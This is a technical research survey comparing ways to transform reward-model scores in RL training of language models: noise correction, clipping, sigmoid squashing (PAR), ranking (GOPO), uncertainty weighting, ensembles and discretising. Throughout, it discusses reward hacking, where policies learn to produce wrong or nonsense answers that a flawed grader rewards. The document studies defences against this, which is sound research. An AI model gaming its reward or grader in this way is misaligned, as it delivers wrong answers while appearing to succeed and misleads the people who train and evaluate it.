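Let $a$ be the probability that the grader accepts a bad response and $b$ the probability that it rejects a good one. If the observed reward $\tilde r$ is 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

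$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-a}{1-a-b}$$

The average of $\tilde r$ is $1-b$ for a good response and $a$ for a bad one, so the average of $\hat r$ is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The correction doesn't show which rewards are wrong, but it makes the rewards right on average. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.3$, an accepted response gets 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4.

For more than two levels, Wang and colleagues replace the two rates with a confusion matrix $C$, whose entries give the probability of observing each level given the true level. If $R$ lists the values of the levels, the corrected values are $C^{-1}R$. They first divide continuous rewards into intervals. Finer intervals lose less detail but require estimates of many more error rates, so the correction works best with a coarse reward. On five Atari games, the correction improved the average score of policies trained with PPO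 by about 80% or more at error rates of 10% and 30%.

The correction increases the variance of the rewards, without limit as $a+b$ approaches 1, where the grader's verdict no longer depends on quality. The correction also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the response's true level. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) generalises the confusion matrix but keeps that assumption.

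El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) applied the binary formula to language models in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation cancels it exactly. They therefore tried two alternatives. One uses Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The other keeps GRPO but divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the rewards would have had without errors.

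A threshold turned the reward model's continuous scores into accept or reject. The error rates were estimated by taking a fifth of the training problems, tampering with half of the correct solutions, and counting the reward model's mistakes. The table gives the accuracy of policies trained with Dr. GRPO when tested on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K).

| Policy | Reward model | Bad accepted | Good rejected | Uncorrected | Corrected |
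|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but this may not be because the correction removed noise. Subtracting the group's mean cancels the $-a$ in the formula, which leaves the ordinary advantage divided by $1-a-b$. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplied every advantage by the same constant, about 1.7 for AceMath and 2.2 for the Llama reward model. This has the same effect as lowering the KL weight $\beta$ and taking larger training steps. A useful control would make those two changes without estimating any error rates.

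A test with artificial errors supports this reading. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped 10% of the rewards for wrong answers and 20% of those for correct ones. Llama-3.2-1B then scored 59.8% without the correction and 71.0% with it, compared with 65.7% when trained on perfect rewards. Noise removal alone can't explain why the corrected run beat the one with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but a better-tuned step size or penalty could explain the gain too.

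The GRPO version does more than rescale, because its estimated standard deviation varies between groups. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 76.5% to 79.1% with the Llama reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with AceMath. But El Mansouri and colleagues also ran the correction with GRPO's ordinary normalisation, where they argue it should have no effect. Those runs scored 72.8% with the Llama model, 3.7 points below the uncorrected run, and 73.1% with AceMath, slightly above it. If the implementations were otherwise identical, chance differences between runs are as large as the reported gains.

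The error rates measured on the calibration set may also not hold during training. AceMath accepted only 2% of the tampered solutions, but far more of the wrong answers in the tests by Tao and colleagues. A policy that learns to exploit the grader will further raise the share of wrong answers accepted. Since the formula gives every accepted response the same value, a wrong answer that always passes still gets the same reward as a correct one.

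Researchers met this problem earlier with video-game agents. A 2024 paper by Huang and co-authors (a different group from the one behind *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*) studied binary rewards from vision-language models, which take both images and text. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* notes that the paper used a separate judge to detect rewards given in error, and cites its observation that false positives often do more harm than false negatives. The Dr. GRPO formula weights the two error rates equally because it treats errors as random. However, a policy can learn to give a wrong answer that the grader always accepts, while a correct answer that the grader always rejects only removes one way to succeed.

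## How does discretising compare with clipping, squashing, ranking and averaging scores?

Researchers have tried several other ways of changing a reward model's scores before using them to train the policy. Clipping limits extreme scores, squashing makes high scores level off towards an upper limit, ranking keeps only the order of the scores, and averaging combines several estimates. All of these can weaken the policy's incentive to exploit misleading scores, but they differ in how they treat equally good answers.

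### The same five scores under each treatment

Suppose GRPO samples five answers to a prompt. The reward model badly overrates one nonsense answer, scoring it 12. It gives two equally good answers 3.0 and 2.5, and two equally bad answers −2.5 and −3.0.

In the table below, clipping moves any score more than one standard deviation from the group's mean back to that limit. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-r})$, turns any score $r$ into a number between 0 and 1. The log-sigmoid is the logarithm of the sigmoid, shifted one point to the right. Ranking spaces the advantages evenly from 2 to −2. The last two rows discretise the scores, the first with one threshold at 0 and the second with three clusters.

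| Treatment | Nonsense (12.0) | Good (3.0) | Good (2.5) | Bad (−2.5) | Bad (−3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1.78 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.91 | −1.00 |
| Clipping | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.24 | −1.02 | −1.15 |
| Sigmoid | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.74 | −1.19 | −1.25 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | −1.08 | −1.35 |
| Ranking | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| One threshold | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
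| Three clusters | 1.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −1.07 | −1.07 |

Every treatment still rewards the nonsense, because each uses only the score. The two sigmoid curves and the single threshold reduce its lead over the good answers the most. Grouping the scores into three clusters leaves it with a large lead, because the nonsense forms its own cluster.

Only the discretised rewards give the two good answers the same advantage. Squashing shrinks the gap between them, from 0.09 to 0.06 with the sigmoid, and ranking widens it to 1.

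Squashing does even less when a whole group is nearly tied. Four good answers with scores of 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4 have raw advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The sigmoid compresses the scores into the range from 0.92 to 0.95, but GRPO then divides by their small standard deviation, which spreads out any scores that aren't exactly tied. The advantages become 1.26, 0.52, −0.37 and −1.42.

### Clipping and squashing in practice

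The most detailed comparison of these transformations comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They argue that a reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), applies the sigmoid to the difference between a response's score and that of a response from the reference policy:

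$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response beats the reference response. Fu and colleagues average it over ten reference responses by default, but found that one was enough.

The log-sigmoid transform comes from a 2024 paper by Zihao Wang and co-authors on combining several rewards. Fu and colleagues describe it as the logarithm of the same sigmoid curve, centred on the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the reference scores. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a response gets a high total only if it does well on every reward. It flattens differences among high scores but keeps differences among low ones, and the transform has no lower limit.

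Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on each version of the reward. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, judged the results after one pass through the training prompts. The win rates below are against the model before reinforcement learning and are corrected for length. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
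| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw scores | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised (running mean and standard deviation) | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (min-max) | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on raw scores destroyed the policy, and clipping the scores did not prevent this, probably because the clipping limits follow the running mean and so rise with the policy's scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the damage.

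Min-max rescaling shrinks all score differences by the same factor, which is equivalent to raising the KL weight $\beta$. Its success suggests that part of PAR's gain, and much of the benefit of a bounded reward in this experiment, may come from a KL penalty that is stronger relative to the reward. Fu and colleagues used a very low weight of 0.005, and in another test, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate.

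PAR also strengthens the penalty more as scores rise above the reference score. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at the reference score, about 0.045 three points above it and about 0.007 five points above it. For small differences in score, PAR therefore has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 4 near the reference score, by about 22 three points above it and by about 150 five points above it. With $\beta=0.005$, a gap of 0.1 in raw score multiplies the optimal policy's odds of choosing the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 485 million. Under PAR, the factor is about 150 near the reference score and 2.5 three points above it. With a threshold, the factor is exactly 1 for any two answers on the same side of the threshold.

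Fu and colleagues also measured where high scores stop being informative. During training, the reward model's predicted probability of beating the reference response tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, and less closely above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, so scores higher than this carried little reliable information in this setting. This supports merging the highest scores, but the finding concerns averages over many responses and doesn't show that the merged responses are equally good.

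The results with GRPO were much less dramatic. Fu and colleagues trained four base models on a second dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the policy trained on raw scores finished slightly ahead of the PAR policy, with a win rate of about 0.84 against 0.81. On Llama-3.1-8B, the raw-score policy's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 late in training. The PAR policy's win rate also declined, but finished near 0.62.

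Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO's lack of a critic, the network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Bounded rewards are easier for a critic to predict than large, variable ones. GRPO's normalisation is probably another reason, since it partly undoes any squashing and completely cancels min-max rescaling when the same range applies to a whole group. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that PAR barely improves the best checkpoint in a run. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

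### The best curve for two classes

The theory of Viswanathan and colleagues makes it possible to ask which transformation would be ideal. Take the two-class version with normally distributed errors (class gap $s$, standard deviation $\sigma$), let $m$ be the midpoint between the class averages, and suppose that half of the reference policy's answers are good. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score $r$ is good are the ratio of the two densities at $r$:

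$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid r)}{P(\text{bad}\mid r)}=\frac{e^{-(r-m-s/2)^2/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-(r-m+s/2)^2/2\sigma^2}}=e^{\,s(r-m)/\sigma^2}$$

The squared terms in $r$ cancel, which leaves an exponent that is linear in the score. Since utility is 0 or 1, the expected utility of an answer equals the probability that it is good:

$$E[u\mid r]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(r-m)/\sigma^2}}$$

This is a sigmoid (logistic) curve, and its steepness depends on the signal-to-noise ratio $\rho=s/\sigma$. An answer that scores a tenth of the class gap above the midpoint is good with probability 60% at $\rho=2$, 83% at $\rho=4$ and 99.995% at $\rho=10$. As the noise shrinks, the curve approaches a hard threshold that steps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint.

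Under these assumptions, the logistic curve is the best possible reward for a policy that can distinguish answers only by their scores. The policy can change how often it gives answers with a certain score, but not their expected utility. Maximising true utility minus the KL penalty is therefore the same problem as maximising the logistic reward minus that penalty, for any $\beta$.

The table shows how much a hard threshold loses by comparison, using the optimal policies at $\rho=2$. The logistic and raw rewards use $\beta=0.05$, with the raw scores scaled to give a class gap of 1. The thresholds are at their low-$\beta$ limit.

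| Reward | Good answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the midpoint | 84% | 0.7 |
| Stricter threshold, passed by a quarter of reference answers | 96% | 1.4 |
| Logistic curve | 97% | 1.4 |
| Raw scores | nearly 100% | 51 |

The logistic curve does much better than the midpoint threshold, but mainly because it is more selective. A stricter threshold comes within about one percentage point of it at the same divergence. If the assumptions hold, the position of the step matters more than whether to use a step or a smooth curve. The result for raw scores again depends on the errors being normally distributed far into the tail.

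PAR's curve has the right shape, but PAR centres it on the reference response's score rather than using the two classes to set its position and steepness. With Skywork V1's scores for the Wimbledon question, the rewards depend heavily on which response is the reference. If it is Djokovic (−1.3), Hsieh (−8.2) gets a reward of only 0.001, although both are champions. If it is Cabal (−15.4), Djokovic and Hsieh both get more than 0.999, and the wrong answer Sock (−18.8) gets 0.03.

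When a reward model's scores are this widely spread, each PAR curve is almost a hard threshold at the reference score. Averaging the curves over many reference responses gives roughly the fraction of those responses that the new response outscores, which is a form of ranking. So PAR can behave like discretising or ranking, depending on the scale of the scores and the number of references.

### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

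A bounded reward protects against a failure that a KL penalty alone can't prevent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a reward that is the sum of true utility and an error. Its result depends on whether the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

If the rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of answers with rewards above a high value $t$ to $c/t$, for a chosen constant $c$. The average reward rises by at least about $c$, because the extra answers are worth more than $t$ each. As $t$ grows, the KL divergence approaches zero.

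For example, suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for any $t$ above 1, and let $c=10$.

| Value $t$ | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

In the second row, the policy behaves exactly as before 99.999% of the time. If the extreme rewards are errors, users gain nothing from the higher average. A stronger KL penalty doesn't help, because this policy's KL divergence is close to zero. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because it divides by a sum $Z$ that is infinite for every $\beta$.

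Capping the reward closes this loophole. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, moving a share $\alpha$ of the probability to the highest-scoring answers can't raise the average by more than $\alpha B$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the general limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\;\le\; B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})/2}$$

At a divergence of 0.0003, the gain is at most about 1.2% of $B$. The argument applies to a two-level reward, a sigmoid and a score clipped at fixed limits. It also applies to the ranks from reward clustering, because a group of eight responses has at most eight classes.

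The cap has to apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that squashing the policy's average reward would fail, because a heavy-tailed error can push the squashed average close to its maximum with very little divergence from the reference policy. Nearly optimal policies would then stay close to the reference policy and have about the same utility.

A policy trained on a bounded reward can still move far from the reference policy. The optimal policy's penalty never exceeds its gain in reward, so with rewards between 0 and 1 its divergence from the reference policy is at most $1/\beta$. This limit is 20 at $\beta=0.05$ and 200 at Fu and colleagues' value of 0.005, both loose enough to allow considerable overoptimisation. The tighter limit of $-\log A$, where $A$ is the share of reference answers in the top class, applies only to two-level rewards.

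GRPO also limits the effect of extreme scores without discretising. In a group of $G$ responses, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 2.6 for a group of eight, however large the highest score is. Protection from heavy tails is therefore a stronger reason to discretise in PPO or RLOO than in GRPO.

It is also unclear whether current reward models need this protection. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random and generated texts, and by searching for token sequences with unusually high scores. The scores of ordinary generated text looked approximately normal, and those of random text showed no clear sign of heavy tails. A policy that used the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts,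 so it can't rule out more extreme scores.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in practice depend on quality, so that answers with large positive errors tend to be bad. Bounding the reward doesn't remove that dependence.

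Limiting rewards can also do harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Real profits and losses are heavy-tailed, so clipping the reward removes the agent's incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Ranking

Ranking protects against extreme scores but makes small differences more important. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ranks:

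$$\hat A_i=2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the response's rank (1 for the highest score). The top response in a group always gets 2 and the bottom response always gets −2. Choi and colleagues argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

That argument is sound when one response really is better. When two responses are equally good, ranking one above the other is an error, and GOPO gives that error full weight. Four equally good answers with scores of 2.03, 2.01, 1.99 and 1.97 get advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, which are further apart than the advantages GRPO would give them. Choi and colleagues describe amplifying small differences as a purpose of the method. Reward clustering also uses ranks, but only between classes.

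Choi and colleagues found that GOPO did better than GRPO, which suggests that small differences are not mostly harmful. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with groups of eight responses and had GPT-5 compare the two methods' policies at the same training step. Over eight checkpoints of the largest model, GOPO won an average of 57% of comparisons on summarisation and 53% on chat. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

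This result counts against discretising, but not decisively. With groups of eight, the root mean square of GOPO's advantages is about 31% larger than GRPO's, so each update moves the policy further. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that GOPO increases KL divergence faster. A run of GRPO with a learning rate about 31% higher would show how much of the gain comes from larger steps. Their validation reward also comes from the reward model, so a faster rise could mean either faster learning or faster overoptimisation. The win rates are better evidence of quality, but they don't show what would happen in much longer runs, where the policy has more time to exploit the reward model.

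### Weighting comparisons by uncertainty

A method can give less weight to unreliable comparisons instead of deciding whether two scores are tied. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a range of plausible rewards. A language model judges the responses, and a small set of labelled answers shows how large its errors usually are. In the simplest version, if 90% of those errors are below 0.2, each new reward gets a range of 0.2 on either side. The full method varies the width between responses and adjusts for changes in the policy's answers during training.

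Let $c_i$ be the centre of a response's range and $h_i$ half its width. The advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac1G\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j)$$

where the constant $\lambda$ controls how quickly uncertainty reduces a comparison's weight. If every range shrinks to a point, the formula gives the advantages of Dr. GRPO.

In Lee and colleagues' example, three responses have centres of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, while their true rewards are 0.54, 0.56 and 0.40. The second response has the highest true reward, but its centre is slightly below the group's average, so Dr. GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.007. The first response has a very wide range, so its comparisons get a weight of 0.72, while the comparison between the other two gets 0.94. With these weights, the second response loses less from its comparison with the first, and its advantage becomes +0.0025. A method that only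 multiplies each response's advantage by a positive factor could not have changed its sign.

Range-GRPO handles uncertainty more sensibly than reward clustering does. More uncertainty always reduces a comparison's influence in Range-GRPO, whereas a noisier score in reward clustering makes two responses less likely to share a class. Range-GRPO also bases its ranges on the judge's actual errors on labelled answers, so they can reflect the judge's consistent mistakes, which dropout tends to miss. This requires a set of answers with known rewards, which reward clustering needs only for choosing its settings.

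Range-GRPO doesn't produce exact ties, however. If two equally good responses have different centres, a consistent difference remains that the policy can learn. Lee and colleagues report that Range-GRPO improved accuracy over the strongest competing method by a relative 5.2% on reasoning benchmarks similar to the training tasks and 7.0% on less similar ones. The competing methods also learned from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled prompts, so these gains are weak evidence of how Range-GRPO would compare with a discretised reward model.

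### Averaging several reward models

Averaging is an older remedy. If several reward models make independent mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel in their average score. But reward models trained on the same preferences share many mistakes. If each of $k$ models has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two models' errors is $c$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

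Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models reduced overoptimisation in two 2024 studies, one by Coste and co-authors and one by Eisenstein and co-authors, but errors that the models share can persist. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and averaging an unlimited number would only halve it. Fu and colleagues describe the earlier research in similar terms.

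WARM, another 2024 method, averages the weights of several reward models into one, so scoring takes less compute than running them all. Fu and colleagues built a version from five reward models trained with different learning rates and random seeds. After one pass through the prompts, the policy trained with it had a win rate of 60.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.1% for a single model's raw scores and 70.8% for PAR. During a second pass, the win rates of WARM and min-max rescaling declined, while PAR's stayed comparatively high and stable.

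Averaging continuous scores almost never produces ties, so it doesn't remove oversensitivity. It could still make discretising work better by raising the signal-to-noise ratio. Five models with a ratio of 2 each and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would have a combined ratio of about 2.6, just above the break-even point of 2.4 for a midpoint threshold. None of these papers tests averaging and discretising together.

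### Direct comparisons

Only Viswanathan and colleagues compare reward clustering with any of these alternatives. They test it against clipping, dropout averaging and a median threshold on the Ties prompts, and against clipping alone in the hedging experiment. Their averaging uses a single reward model, so the results don't show how averaging several separately trained models would perform.

Papers differ in how much they clip. Viswanathan and colleagues clip the 20% of scores in the tails, whereas Fu and colleagues clip at one standard deviation from a running mean, which would affect about 32% of normally distributed scores. Both methods create ties at each end of the scale and leave the middle unchanged. With two equally common classes and a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, clipping at one standard deviation would give exactly the same score to both members of only about 17% of equally good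 pairs, compared with 96% for a threshold at the midpoint.

Fu and colleagues don't include a discretised reward in their comparison, and Choi and colleagues compare GOPO only with GRPO. Their results can't be compared directly with those for reward clustering, because the policies, reward models, training algorithms and judges all differ.

A fair test would apply every method to the same reward model and include prompts with many equally good answers, where the methods' effects should differ most. On the Wimbledon question, ranking should push the policy strongly towards whichever champion scores highest. PAR should push it only weakly towards the highest scorer among champions who score well above the reference answer, and a threshold below all the champions' scores shouldn't push it towards any particular champion.
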